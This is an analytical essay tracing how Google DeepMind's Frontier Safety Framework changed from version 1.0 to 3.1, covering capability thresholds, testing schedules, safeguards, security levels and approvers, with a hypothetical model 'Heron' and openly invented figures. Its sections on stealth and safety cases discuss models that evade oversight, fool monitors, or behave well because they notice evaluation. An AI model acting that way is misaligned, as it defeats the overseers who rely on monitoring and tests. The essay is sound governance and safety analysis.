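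An expected-harm threshold also depends on conditions outside the model. If power companies improved their defences next year, Heron could fall below the critical level even though the model itself had not changed. That is sensible if the defences are real, but it gives Google another thing to estimate and another way to conclude that a model is safe enough.

Some evidence suggests that the change raised the bar for counting a capability as critical. Google DeepMind (2025) described the 3.0 definitions as "sharpened" to pick out the threats that need the strictest treatment, which implies that some others no longer qualify. Google also removed its statement in version 2.0 that the levels were conservative and that it wasn't clear how far they would translate into real harm. Under version 3.0, Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the one for CBRN, which the older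 Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached under the previous version. The CBRN alert may now identify dangerous models more accurately, or it may just be less sensitive. We can't tell which from the framework because Google doesn't include its alert thresholds there.

### AI research

Google has one level for models that speed up AI research and another for models that automate it. In version 1.0, a model reached the acceleration level if it could significantly speed up research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress (getting more capability from the same computing power). In version 2.0, Google changed the example to doubling the pace of AI progress compared with 2020 to 2024. In version 3.0, it removed the figure and the dates.

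The change from 3X to 2x did not necessarily lower the threshold, because the first figure measures progress in algorithms and the second measures AI progress as a whole, which also comes from using more computing power. Suppose better algorithms supplied half of the progress in 2020 to 2024 and extra computing power supplied the other half. Tripling the algorithmic half gives 3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, so overall progress doubles and the two versions set the same threshold. If algorithms supplied only a third, tripling that share gives about 1.67, and a model that just reached the version 1.0 threshold would fall short of the one in version 2.0. Google did not say what split it had in mind.

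Both figures were also introduced with "e.g.", as examples rather than strict tests. The tenfold cut in the cost of cyberattacks was the only number Google made a condition of a threshold, and it stayed in the framework for less than eight months.

Google's decision to drop the dates may matter more than its decision to drop the 2x figure. Suppose AI progress ran at 10 units a year from 2020 to 2024, then at 15 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. The 2026 rate would be double the 2020 to 2024 rate, which would match Google's old example, but a third higher than the 2025 rate. Both are comparisons with "historical rates", and Google doesn't specify which period it would use. If the period includes recent years, each speed-up raises the baseline and makes the next one look more normal.

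The level's wording also changed from covering a model that "could" accelerate research in version 1.0, to one that "can or has been used" to do so in version 2.0, to only one that "has been used" to do so since version 3.0. Read literally, the current wording excludes a model that Google has just finished training, because a model must already have sped up AI progress to reach the level.

Google has a reasonable argument for judging a model's AI research ability by the company's own rate of progress. With biological weapons, it must allow for outsiders who try harder than its own testers to get dangerous help from a model. It doesn't expect any outsider to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own progress is good evidence of what the model can do, probably better than a test score. The alert threshold should give some warning before the model reaches the critical level,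 but in version 3.0 Google allows itself to base this alert on its own progress too. It might then get the warning only after its researchers had come to depend on the model, which is a bad time to consider restricting it.

The automation level has moved in the other direction, since a model no longer has to be far cheaper than human researchers to reach it. In 2024 a model had to automate the whole process of AI research "at a fraction of human labor costs", potentially causing growth that keeps getting faster. In version 2.0 it had to do this at a cost competitive with that of people using AI tools. Since version 3.0, roughly equal cost is enough.

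The current level also refers to the work of "any team of researchers at Google" trying to improve AI capabilities, rather than to the whole process. This could mean that the model can replace at least one such team, which would make the threshold much lower than before, or that it can replace every such team, which would leave the threshold close to the old one.

Google also broadened the risks it associates with models that can do AI research. The first two versions focused on misuse, especially by someone who stole such a model and used it to build more powerful ones. Version 3.0 moved AI research out of the misuse section and added that these models might be better at undermining human control, and that their usefulness might tempt companies to deploy them more widely and take more risk.

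Google has not replaced the missing numbers elsewhere. It considers the dangers of automated research too abstract and too new to model quantitatively, and says in its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro that it set these levels where its research indicated "in a holistic sense" a need for stronger safeguards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Readers could have compared this finding with the 2x figure in version 2.0, but under version 3.1 they have to rely on Google's judgment of what counts as "significant".

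### Manipulation

Harmful manipulation is the only new area of misuse since version 2.0. A model reaches the critical level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts" while they interact with it, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm at severe scale. Google doesn't identify these contexts in the framework, so an outsider testing a model against this level would not know whether to study voting, investment, medical decisions or something else.

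The wording about interaction fits a chatbot that persuades someone over a long conversation better than it fits a model that writes a million fake news articles. People who read those articles never interact with the model, but such propaganda may also do great harm.

Google distinguishes between the harm persuasion does to a person's ability to reason and decide freely, which happens even if nothing else goes wrong, and the harm that follows, such as lost money, injury or damage to democracy. The framework covers only the second kind because it focuses on severe harm. A model could therefore manipulate a great many people without reaching the critical level if the consequences were mild or hard to trace.

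Google still calls the manipulation level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. But the level has the same standing as the other misuse levels, with safeguards and an approval step before release. In Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a Google DeepMind representative said the company had developed new tests for manipulation, including studies with human participants. Adding the level clearly broadened the framework, though outsiders can do little to check how Google applies it.

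### Autonomy and stealth

Version 1.0 had an autonomy level for a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to keep additional copies of itself running on rented hardware. Google dropped this level in version 2.0, mainly because it thought the new section on deceptive alignment covered most of the risk.

The old autonomy level and the new level about stealth only partly overlap. In 2024 Google classed autonomy as a misuse risk. A criminal might tell a model to earn money and copy itself, and the model might obey throughout. It would have no need to hide from the person running it, so a level about stealth could easily miss it. A tester could also watch for the behavior the old level described, in which the model rents a server, pays for it and starts a copy.

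In its place Google added two levels for models that might work against the people in charge of them. Both concern instrumental reasoning, or working out which steps would achieve a goal. A model reaches the lower level when it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" it significantly undermining human control if there are no extra safeguards. It reaches the higher level when Google can't rule this out even while monitoring what the model writes, including its reasoning notes. These definitions are vague about capability, but they rightly put the burden of proof on Google, because a model reaches a level if Google can't show that it is safe.

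In version 3.0 Google weakened these two levels, calling them "illustrative only" and attaching no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The safeguard for the lower level had been a monitoring system that Google would use in high-stakes deployments, but version 3.0 said only that such a system "may be applied" in high-stakes deployments inside the company. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* therefore correctly describes misalignment as still exploratory at that point. However, version 3.0 also linked the AI research levels, which did have full criteria, to loss of human control. This may be what Google meant when it claimed to have moved past the exploratory stage.

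Version 3.1 turned the lower level into a tracked level called Stealth and Situational Awareness and left its definition almost unchanged. This was a formal demotion, since a model that could significantly undermine human control now counts as a risk of significant but not severe harm. But the tracked level is stronger than the critical level it replaced, which had no duties attached. Once a model reaches the tracked level, Google "will" periodically assess the risk, including the risk from internal uses such as building security systems or automating AI research. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards.

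The higher level is gone, and version 3.1 has no direct replacement for it. Google now expects the danger from misalignment to become severe at the AI research levels. In its modelling for Gemini 3 Pro, Google concluded that a model would need "top human-level stealth" to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions, which gives some support for ranking basic stealth lower. But that conclusion also seems to call for a critical level at top human-level stealth, and the framework doesn't have one. A model that could fool its monitors but was mediocre at AI research would only have reached the lower tier. Both abilities require a generally capable model, so they may well arrive together, but Google can't be sure they will.

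A careful risk assessment should catch such a model anyway, because monitoring that a model can evade does little to reduce the risk. But Google also allows itself to accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to be inclined to cause harm. This judgement is hardest to make about models that reach the level, because a model with enough awareness of its situation may notice that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. Zvi found that Gemini 4 Argon was much more aware of evaluations than its predecessors.

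### What a tracked level requires

A model that reaches either tracked level goes through most of the process for critical levels, including internal approval before Google releases it to outside users. For stealth, Google also requires approval before its staff use the model for high-risk work. Neither rule applies to further development, so Google can keep training a model before accepting its residual risk.

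Google defines alert thresholds only for critical levels, so it has no formal warning that a model is about to reach a tracked level. For tracked levels, it also doesn't require a safety case or recommend a particular level of security. These omissions are mostly defensible for lesser harms, but the missing alert is odd because early notice was a large part of the reason for having a lower tier.

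Tracked levels also cover only two areas, and there are none for cyberattacks or manipulation. Rijo noticed that the change log refers to CBRN tracked levels in the plural, but the document defines just one. Google says it may add more tracked levels.

Google has added this tier below the critical levels but nothing above them. Every critical level in version 3.1 has "level 1" in its name, and none has a level 2. The framework therefore does not distinguish a model that just reaches the CBRN level from one that could help kill a hundred times as many people. In 2024 Google expected to add higher levels, especially once models came close to the existing ones. Models may now be that close, since Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without its safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for both cyberattacks and biological weapons.

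## When a model must be tested

A critical capability level only helps if Google tests for it before a model reaches it. In 2024, Google aimed to test each time a model grew by a set amount or trained for a set period. Since version 3.0, the main trigger for testing has been a release outside the company.

### The 2024 interval and its buffer

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind was "aiming" to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, the further training a model gets after its main training run.

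Effective compute is a single number that combines the gains from more computing power, a larger model, more training data and better training methods. Google can combine these gains by using scaling laws, which are regular patterns in how performance rises with model size, data and computing power. If Google trained a new model with three times the computing power of the last one and a method twice as efficient, effective compute would rise 3 × 2 = 6 times, and a test would be due. Google estimated that a sixfold rise roughly meant a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. That fits a model whose size and training data grow at the same rate, since the computing power needed is roughly proportional to size times data, and the square root of 6 is about 2.45.

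Fine-tuning needed a separate, time-based testing schedule because it can improve a model a lot with little extra computing power. Anthropic had a similar rule in a policy that METR quotes, and said it counted calendar months because it had no better way to measure such gains.

Google made the safety buffer as large as the interval between tests. It planned to design the early warning evaluations so that a model would set off the alert before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. Suppose Heron would reach the cyber level at 600 units of effective compute. The alert then has to go off for any version of Heron at 100 units or more. If Google tests Heron at 50 units, the next test comes at 300, and the alert goes off while Heron's effective compute still has to double to reach the level. If Google tests at 99 units, there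 is no alert, and the next test comes at 594, which would leave Google little time to prepare but would still warn it before Heron reached the level.

The buffer only works if Google keeps to the interval. If it tested Heron at 99 units and then waited for a tenfold increase, Heron would reach 990 units before its next test. The buffer and the interval depend on each other, and version 1.0 stated both.

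*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind research paper from April 2025, describes setting the buffer in effective compute or in months as "present practice". Google had removed both figures from its own framework two months earlier.

### From "regularly" to release

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said only that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", which a test every two years would satisfy. It also intended to test any of them that might show an exceptional jump in ability and, "where appropriate", to assess the risks before and during training. It kept the safety buffer but no longer gave its size. Without knowing when the next test is, a reader can't tell whether the alert threshold is low enough.

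Google DeepMind brought back a definite trigger for testing in version 3.0. It would assess a new frontier model for its first external deployment, and assess later versions if they had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. To spot such gains, it would run general tests of skills such as coding and reasoning, for example when a training run ended. This duty lasted until Google retired the model or released a more capable one.

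*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that the frequency of testing should not depend on noticing a jump, because by then the jump may already be too large for the safeguards. It also criticises Google for not describing the safety buffer. Using general tests to decide when to run dangerous-capability tests could also miss a model that gets much better at one dangerous task, such as planning the production of a toxin, while its general scores hardly move.

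In version 3.1, Google DeepMind tightened some parts of this rule. The first assessment must now come "prior to" the first external deployment, whereas version 3.0 used the word "for". Google also compares each new version of a model with the last one that had a full assessment, so small gains add up. If each of five updates made a model 10% better, the fifth version would be about 61% better than the one Google last tested. Google also no longer stops reassessing an older model when it releases a stronger one.

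But a material gain is no longer enough to require another full assessment. Google must also believe that the gain could materially undermine its case for accepting the model's risks. Google gave this concern as its reason for testing again in version 3.0 and made it a second condition in version 3.1. If Heron only got better at translating Finnish, Google could skip the cyber tests, which seems sensible. Version 3.0 already let Google skip steps where an earlier assessment still held, so the practical change may be small. However, Google has to make this judgement before running the full tests that would best inform it. It "may" run light versions of the early warning evaluations first, but it doesn't have to.

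Much of this wording comes from regulation. The European Union's Code of Practice, as METR quotes it, also calls for a new assessment when something has materially undermined the case for accepting a model's risks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new text partly because it clarifies how Google meets such obligations. The code also requires signatories to reassess their most capable models on the market at least every six months. Google's framework includes the first requirement but not the six-month limit.

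A footnote in version 3.1 also lets Google skip the full assessment for low-risk external deployments, which the glossary defines as small, private releases to particular groups or organisations. To do so, Google's "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable even if the model has reached a tracked or critical level. For a critical level, that finding must include a safety case.

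Google presumably assumes the worst about the model and asks whether the small release would still be safe. This is a cautious substitute for a test if Google does assume the worst. It also lets outside evaluators, who are themselves a small group of trusted testers, get the access they need to test a model. But Google doesn't say how small the group must be or how long such a release can last.

### Five months of further training

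Suppose Google tests Heron and releases it to the public on 1 January, trains it further until the end of May, and gives the improved version to twenty trusted testers on 1 June.

| Version | 1 January: public release | January to May: further training | 1 June: trusted testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | No test tied to the release | Google aims to test around 1 April, or sooner after a sixfold rise in effective compute | No test due until about 1 July |
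| 2.0 | No test tied to the release | Google intends to test "regularly", and also if Heron might show an exceptional jump | No test tied to the offer |
| 3.0 | Google assesses Heron for the release | General tests may follow a training run; a material gain requires a new assessment | No exemption for small groups, but no stated deadline for the new assessment |
| 3.1 | Google assesses Heron before the release | Google checks for a material gain when the training run ends | Full assessment only if the gain could also undermine the case for accepting the risk; Google can use the exemption |

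Suppose Heron completed eight of the twenty simulated break-ins in January, nine in April and twelve by June, with the alert threshold at ten. Under version 1.0, Google would find Heron below the threshold in April and above it in July, a month after the testers got the model. Under version 2.0, nobody outside Google could say when it would find out. Under version 3.0, Google would find out once the general tests showed a material gain and prompted a new assessment, probably around June.

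Under version 3.1, Google could use the exemption and not find this out until it prepared a wider release. Twenty trusted testers are unlikely to do much harm with this Heron, which is still four break-ins below the critical level. The bigger problem is that Google would start its response plan later, while its own staff might already be using the model.

### A release date or a calendar

The release trigger is firmer than the old interval in three ways. Google was only "aiming" to keep to the interval, whereas in versions 3.0 and 3.1 it says that it conducts the assessment. Releases are also public, so outsiders know when an assessment should have happened, which they couldn't know when the trigger was a sixfold increase in effective compute. And under version 1.0, Google could release a model nearly three months of fine-tuning after its last test, relying on the buffer to cover the difference.

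The newer rule probably handles misuse by the public better. Most people who might misuse Heron can't do so until Google releases it, and that is when the assessment has to be ready.

The case is much weaker for dangers that arise before release. METR points out that having a dangerous model is risky if its developer can't protect the weights from theft. A model could also sabotage Google's work or speed up AI research without any outsider using it. Suppose Google finishes the main training of Heron's successor in January, keeps fine-tuning it while engineers use it to write code, and releases it in October. Under version 1.0, Google would have aimed to test the model around April, July and October. Version 3.1 sets a definite deadline for only one full assessment, which must come before the October release.

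Long gaps between tests also require a larger buffer. If the successor has twenty times the effective compute of the last model Google tested, a sixfold buffer is too small. Google would need to know the size of the jump in advance to set the right buffer. The glossary in version 3.1 describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. That may just be loose wording, but a marginal gap is hard to reconcile with testing mainly at release.

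Google's framework partly covers models that have not been released. In both newer versions, Google says it carries out parts of the process throughout development, although version 3.1 adds "as appropriate". For AI research, Google can monitor how much its own researchers speed up without waiting for a release. The periodic assessments at the tracked level for stealth also cover internal use, but Google must first discover that a model has reached that level, and it has set no deadline for doing so while the model stays inside the company.

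California's Senate Bill 53 may fill some of the gap. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The bill still leaves developers to decide what to test.

Google could have required tests both before release and on a regular schedule. According to METR's December 2025 comparison, Microsoft first checks a model during and after the main training run and before deployment, then repeats the check at least every six months. Anthropic's policy at the time required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. The South Korean company Naver aimed to test quarterly, or sooner after a sixfold gain in performance, a schedule close to Google's original rule.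 OpenAI's framework covered major new agents that the company used only internally.

Testing on a fixed schedule also catches improvements that happen outside the model. Someone might write better software for running Heron, so that it managed fourteen break-ins instead of eleven without further training. Google currently starts a new assessment when there is a new version of the model, so this gain might not trigger one. Google does say it monitors models after release, and it may test more often if progress speeds up.

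### How hard Google tests, and who else does

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can really do. In version 1.0, Google counted any capability that a model could gain through "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding (the software and tools that help a model carry out a task). It also said it was still working on giving its evaluators the best techniques. In versions 2.0 and 3.0, Google said it would "seek to" give models appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations. Version 3.1 adds inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering, and makes the choice of methods depend on the particular threat.

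Google still doesn't promise to test a version of a model without safety training, even though that training can make a model refuse a dangerous task it could do. In passages METR quotes, Anthropic said it would test models without safety mechanisms that could hide their abilities, and OpenAI said it would use versions that almost never refuse on safety grounds. OpenAI also treated its results as a lower bound on what a model might do in use. Google may follow similar practices, since "other augmentations" could cover them, but it hasn't committed to them in the framework.

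Google's wording on outside evaluators has become more definite but not much more binding. In 2024 Google planned to "explore" how to involve independent third parties. In version 2.0 it said it "may" use external evaluators if it needed their expertise to judge how close a model was to a critical level. Since version 3.0 it has listed external evaluations among the further analysis it conducts "as appropriate". The overview refers to involving outsiders where "required or appropriate", which could cover legal duties. No version guarantees outside evaluators a test before release, a minimum amount of time, or access to a model without its safeguards.

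### Evidence of how often Google tests

Public statements that a test took place don't show how often Google tests. When it announced version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had used the framework in evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. That April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the latest Gemini model had undergone "pre-release testing". Readers would also need to know which version Google tested and how long before release.

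Google now publishes much more. Zvi counted 217 pages in the safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, although he often couldn't tell what its scores meant. A report on each major release can show that Google tested at least once per release, but readers can work out the gaps between tests only if the report dates each round and identifies the checkpoint, the saved version of the model that Google tested.

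Readers would also need the increase in effective compute and the months of fine-tuning since the previous round to check the old interval. They could check the newer rule only if they knew when Google's staff and the first outsiders got access, and when Google decided not to test again. Google could provide some of this in a yearly count, reporting, for instance, that it released twelve updated versions, fully assessed three, found no material gain in seven and used the low-risk exemption for two. The framework doesn't require Google to publish any of this information, though it would reveal little that could help a rival or an attacker.

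## From fixed safeguard levels to case-by-case approval

When a test shows that a model is close to a critical capability level, Google has to decide how strongly to protect it. In version 1.0 of the framework, Google described one scale of safeguards for models in use and another for protecting their weights, but did not link either scale to specific dangers. Since version 2.0, it has recommended a security level for the weights for most dangers and judged safeguards for models in use case by case.

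### The two scales of 2024

In version 1.0, Google described four levels of deployment mitigations. These relied partly on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

| Deployment level | Aim | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keep to the status quo | General safety training and filters against misuse |
| 1 | Target the critical capability | Where appropriate, all the usual industry safeguards against that capability, with red-teaming from time to time |
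| 2 | Keep incidents below a number set in advance | Similar safeguards, but no release until tests show that they meet a target; some protection against misuse by staff |
| 3 | Prevent all access to the capability | No established technical method; very restricted and monitored use inside Google |

Levels 1 and 2 involved much the same safeguards and differed mainly in how much proof Google needed before release. At level 1, Google could release the model and keep checking the safeguards. At level 2, it first had to use a safety case to set a target for how well the safeguards must hold up, and a red team had to confirm that the safeguards met that target. Google called the technology for level 3 an open research problem, so the only obvious way to reach that level in 2024 was to keep the model from the public.

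The scale for security had five levels. Google gave a rough equivalent on RAND's scale for every level except the lowest.

| Security level | Main measures | RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Multi-factor login, basic access controls, secure software practices, red-teaming | None given |
| 1 | Limited access to the most valuable weights, locked-down storage, a record of each model's origin that nobody can forge | About 3 |
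| 2 | Nobody outside the core research team can reach the weights alone, except for a business need | About 3 to 4 |
| 3 | Developers can reach the weights only from hardened, closely logged workstations | About 4 |
| 4 | People generally can't reach the weights at all, even together; special hardware protects them | About 5 |

Most of these measures restrict Google's own staff. They also help against outsiders, since a hacker who takes over an employee's account can copy only what that employee could.

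Google postponed matching these levels to particular dangers until it better understood the risks. If Heron had helped an amateur make a known pathogen in 2024, Google could have followed the document either by releasing Heron with the usual industry filters or by keeping it from the public altogether. Google also called the deployment measures illustrative. It connected the security and deployment scales only once, when it gave security level 2 as an example of the protection that might come with deployment level 2.

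### One process for every critical level

In version 2.0, Google replaced the four deployment levels with a single process, which it adapted from the old level 2 and thought worth applying to every critical level. The process has four steps:

1. Google develops safeguards against the dangerous capability.
2. It tests them and writes a safety case, taking into account how likely misuse is and how much harm it would do.
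3. A governance body inside the company decides whether the safety case is adequate. Only then can the model become generally available.
4. After the release, Google updates the safety case and, if necessary, the safeguards.

This raised the minimum requirement for models that could be misused. Under version 1.0, Google could have put a model with a critical capability at deployment level 1 and released it without a safety case. From February 2025, every such model needed a safety case before general release.

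But the new process leaves out the target from the old level 2, where Google would have decided beforehand how many incidents it could tolerate. Google can now build the safeguards, see how well they work, and then argue that the result is good enough.

The approval step also covered only general availability, which Google defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions on who can use the model or for what purpose. Google could therefore have offered Heron to selected companies before anyone approved the safety case. Use inside Google didn't need approval either, although the old level 2 had included some monitoring of large internal deployments.

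Google closed much of this gap in version 3.0, which required approval before any external deployment of a model at a critical level for misuse or AI research. For the AI research levels, it also required approval before large-scale internal use.

In version 3.1, Google replaced "large scale" with "high-risk", meaning internal uses that could enable severe threats. A model that five engineers use to write Google's security software would now need approval, but a company-wide email assistant probably would not. Risk is a better test than size, but Google decides which uses are risky, and an outsider might find it easier to count users than to judge risk.

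Google has never extended this approval to internal use of models at the weapons, cyber or manipulation levels. It explains in version 3.1 that background checks and access restrictions already deal with the risk of staff misusing such models. This is in some tension with Google's decision to strengthen security in the same version, partly against insiders. Google may think that an employee who steals the weights can do more harm than one who only asks the model questions. That is probably true, but an employee could still learn a lot by questioning a model without safeguards.

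### Safety cases and residual risk

Version 3.1 also changed what the approvers review. In version 3.0, the whole assessment of the safeguards took the form of a safety case. Under version 3.1, Google starts with a residual risk assessment, including for models at the lower, tracked levels, and adds a safety case only if the model has reached a critical level. This lets Google review less severe dangers with less paperwork.

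Google lists nearly the same considerations for the safety case as for the residual risk assessment, so it is less clear what the safety case adds at a critical level. Presumably the assessment estimates the danger, and the safety case sets out the argument so that a reviewer can challenge it. Google calls a safety case an "assessable argument" but doesn't promise to show it to anyone outside the company.

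Some of the smaller wording changes loosened the framework and others tightened it. In version 2.0 Google said it "will" update safety cases after release through red-teaming. Since version 3.0 it has said it "may" update them if monitoring shows a need, but it now sends any important update back to the approvers. In version 3.0 it introduced its conditions for accepting a risk with "for example", which left room for other grounds, but it deleted those words in version 3.1.

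The standard for misaligned models became weaker. In version 2.0, Google described what a safety case for such a model should prove, in more detail than it has given for any other danger. Developers could argue that the model could not substantially undermine human control. Otherwise, they could argue that automated monitoring would catch it, and support this with a control evaluation, in which a red team tests whether the monitoring works. The argument had to hold "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control".

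In version 2.0, Google presented this as what developers should do in future, so it wasn't yet a rule, and it dropped the passage in version 3.0. Under version 3.1, Google can instead rely on its judgement that a model is very unlikely to have harmful inclinations. The 2.0 approach is safer because it doesn't depend on anyone being right about a model's inclinations. It is also more demanding, and Google might have to hold back many models that would never have caused harm.

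### What the approvers can take into account

In version 2.0 Google mentioned only the likelihood and consequences of misuse. Since version 3.0, Google has given a longer list for misuse:

- how well the safeguards work, for example how often the model refuses dangerous requests and resists jailbreaks;
- how likely misuse is and how much harm it would do, whether the model might become more capable later, and whether someone could get round the safeguards or switch them off;
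- how widely Google plans to release the model;
- what other companies' public models can do and how well those companies guard them;
- how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and how badly it turned out.

For AI research and misalignment, Google leaves out the comparison with other companies and considers the model's tendencies. Outsiders can learn more about how Google thinks from the longer list. But Google says only that an assessment "could" take these factors into account and gives them no weights, so two reviewers could reach opposite decisions using the same list.

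A calculation with invented numbers shows why the scope of a release belongs on the list. Suppose Google plans to release Heron to 10 million people, and one in 100,000 of them will try to get help with a biological weapon. That makes 100 people. Each tries 50 times a year, the safeguards fail on 0.4% of attempts, and monitoring stops three quarters of the failures before they do any harm:

- Dangerous answers: 100 × 50 × 0.004 = 20 a year.
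- Incidents that remain after monitoring: 20 × 0.25 = 5 a year.

Now suppose Google offers Heron only to thirty vaccine laboratories with 20 staff each. If these 600 people are no more likely to misuse it than members of the public, the expected number of incidents falls to 0.0003 a year. Safeguards that are far too weak for a public release could therefore be adequate for the laboratories. Trained staff could do more with a dangerous answer, so this comparison somewhat understates the risk of the smaller release. If Google had fixed one set of safeguards for all models at the weapons level, it would have had to treat both releases alike or write exceptions.

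The example also shows what Google gave up. Under the old deployment level 2, Google might have set a limit before testing, such as two incidents a year. Heron would then have failed, and Google would have had to cut the failure rate from 0.4% to 0.16% before the public release. In the newer process, the approvers see an estimate of five incidents a year and decide whether that is acceptable. They may have good reasons to accept it, but nobody outside Google can tell whether they would also have accepted ten.

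### From thresholds to security levels

The table shows the security level that Google has recommended for each critical level, in RAND's numbering except for "2+".

| Critical level | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | None assigned | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | None assigned | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Manipulation | No such threshold | No such threshold | 2 | 2+ |
| AI research: acceleration | None assigned | 3 | 3 | 3 |
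| AI research: automation | None assigned | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Google explained these recommendations in version 2.0. It recommended level 2 for models that could help with weapons because the people they would help most have few resources and probably couldn't steal them. For cyberattacks, it thought better defences might offset some of the harm from a theft, and it didn't want stricter security to slow innovation. It recommended level 3 for models that speed up AI research because a thief could use one to build more powerful models. It recommended level 4 for models that fully automate the research, though only alongside the rest of the industry, because it thought the theft of one could be catastrophic.

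The argument about weapons is weaker than it first seems, because whoever steals a model's weights need not be the one who uses them in an attack. A skilled criminal group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and people with few resources could then use them. Google partly recognises this when it says a leak could be highly damaging. The argument still supports some difference between the levels.

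### Why the two scales don't match

Security level 2 is a weaker standard in version 2.0 than in version 1.0. Version 1.0 used Google's own scale, on which Google placed level 1 at about RAND's level 3 and level 2 somewhere between RAND's levels 3 and 4. Version 2.0 instead used RAND's scale and recommended level 2 for weapons and cyberattacks, which is weaker than anything on Google's 2024 scale except, perhaps, level 0.

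This doesn't prove that Google lowered its security for those dangers, because it had never assigned them a level. One hint that it did is that Google adapted its new approval process from deployment level 2. In 2024, it had given security level 2 as an example of the protection for that deployment level. If Google had carried the example over to the new process, a model at the weapons level would have had security of about RAND's level 3 or 4. But it was only an example, and Google had not said that such a model belonged at deployment level 2.

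The scales also measure different things. RAND's scale ranks security by the attackers a developer can withstand, while Google's old scale mostly ranked it by how few people could reach the weights and by what route. A company could give every developer a hardened workstation and still lose its weights through a badly guarded data centre. Google's conversions between the scales are approximate, and it based them on a RAND working paper rather than the full report it used for version 2.0.

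When Google adopted the RAND levels, it specified that it meant their goals and principles, not the concrete measures RAND lists for each level. It had decent grounds, since RAND says those measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. AI security also changes quickly, and a list of measures can go out of date. But goals are harder to audit than measures. An inspector can see whether developers use hardened workstations, but deciding whether a company could withstand a particular kind of attacker takes a lot of testing and judgement.

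In version 3.0, Google brought back some concrete measures as examples. For level 2, these included physical security, authentication and secure storage of models. For level 3, Google added measures to stop one person from accessing the weights alone, which had defined level 2 on Google's own scale in 2024. For level 4, it added isolation of the weights and stronger security at data centres. Google said each level "may include" these measures, so the absence of one wouldn't show that it had missed the level.

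### What "2+" adds

Google gives six examples of what Security Level 2+ may add to RAND's second level:

- teams that deal only with insider risk;
- background checks and identity checks for staff with sensitive access;
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering;
- sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, for handling untrusted material;
- red-teaming that imitates well-resourced attackers;
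- an active search for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour.

In version 3.1, Google also widened the purpose of its security from preventing theft to preventing tampering as well. Someone who can alter Heron's weights may be able to remove its safeguards while it is still running on Google's own computers. The change also affects the higher levels, 3 and 4, because Google now describes them as building on 2+.

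*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the change especially valuable because people increasingly see insiders as a serious threat to AI companies. The written standard is certainly higher, but practice may not have changed much. The insider threat programme and simulated attacks that a DeepMind staff member mentioned to Stein-Perlman in 2024 resemble two of these examples. Google may have improved them since, and writing down an existing practice has some value because dropping it later would be more embarrassing.

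Level 2+ still isn't designed to stop states from stealing models. Google acknowledges that well-resourced state actors might want a model very good at cyberattacks, but it decides against higher security because that would hinder innovation and because society might adapt. It gave the same reasons for level 2 in version 3.0. If either reason turned out to be wrong, a state could steal a model that Google considered capable of causing additional severe harm.

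### Who approves

Google named no approving body in version 1.0. In version 2.0, it said that when a model reached an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve the response plan, such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how Google was carrying out the framework.

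Even this wording let Google use any one of the councils or some other body, because it included "such as" and "and/or". Google named the councils only in connection with response plans, and it didn't say which body would judge a safety case before release, who sat on the councils or how they reached decisions. But because Google had named the councils, an outsider such as a lawmaker could at least have asked whether the AGI Safety Council had met before a particular launch.

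In version 3.0, Google removed the three names and no longer required anyone to approve a response plan. It gave the decision on release to "the appropriate governance function". A "function" could be a single office or manager, while "body" suggests a group. Google kept this phrase in version 3.1 and added a governance paragraph, which doesn't specify whether the people who approve a launch report to someone who wants it to go ahead.

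The same councils may still be doing the same work. Committee names can go out of date when a company reorganises, but Google could name the body that currently decides and update the name when it changes. In version 3.0, Google strengthened a related check. It now assesses at least once a year whether it has followed the framework, and corporate governance bodies review the result. This is firmer than a "periodic" review, but Google could have made that change and still named the approvers.

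### A weapons model under each version

Suppose Google finds that Heron would help a small group with little money make a known pathogen and kill thousands of people. That is enough to reach the threshold in every version of the framework, and Heron has reached no other threshold. Google wants to let its staff use Heron for routine programming, offer it to the thirty vaccine laboratories, and later release it to the public.

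| Version | Staff use | Vaccine laboratories | Public release | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | No approval step | "Appropriate" safeguards; no approval step | As for the laboratories | "Appropriate" security; no level assigned |
| 2.0 | No approval needed | No approval needed while access stays restricted | Approved safety case | RAND level 2 recommended |
| 3.0 | No approval needed | Approved safety case | Approved safety case | RAND level 2 recommended |
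| 3.1 | No approval needed | Approved residual risk assessment with a safety case | As for the laboratories | Level 2+ recommended |

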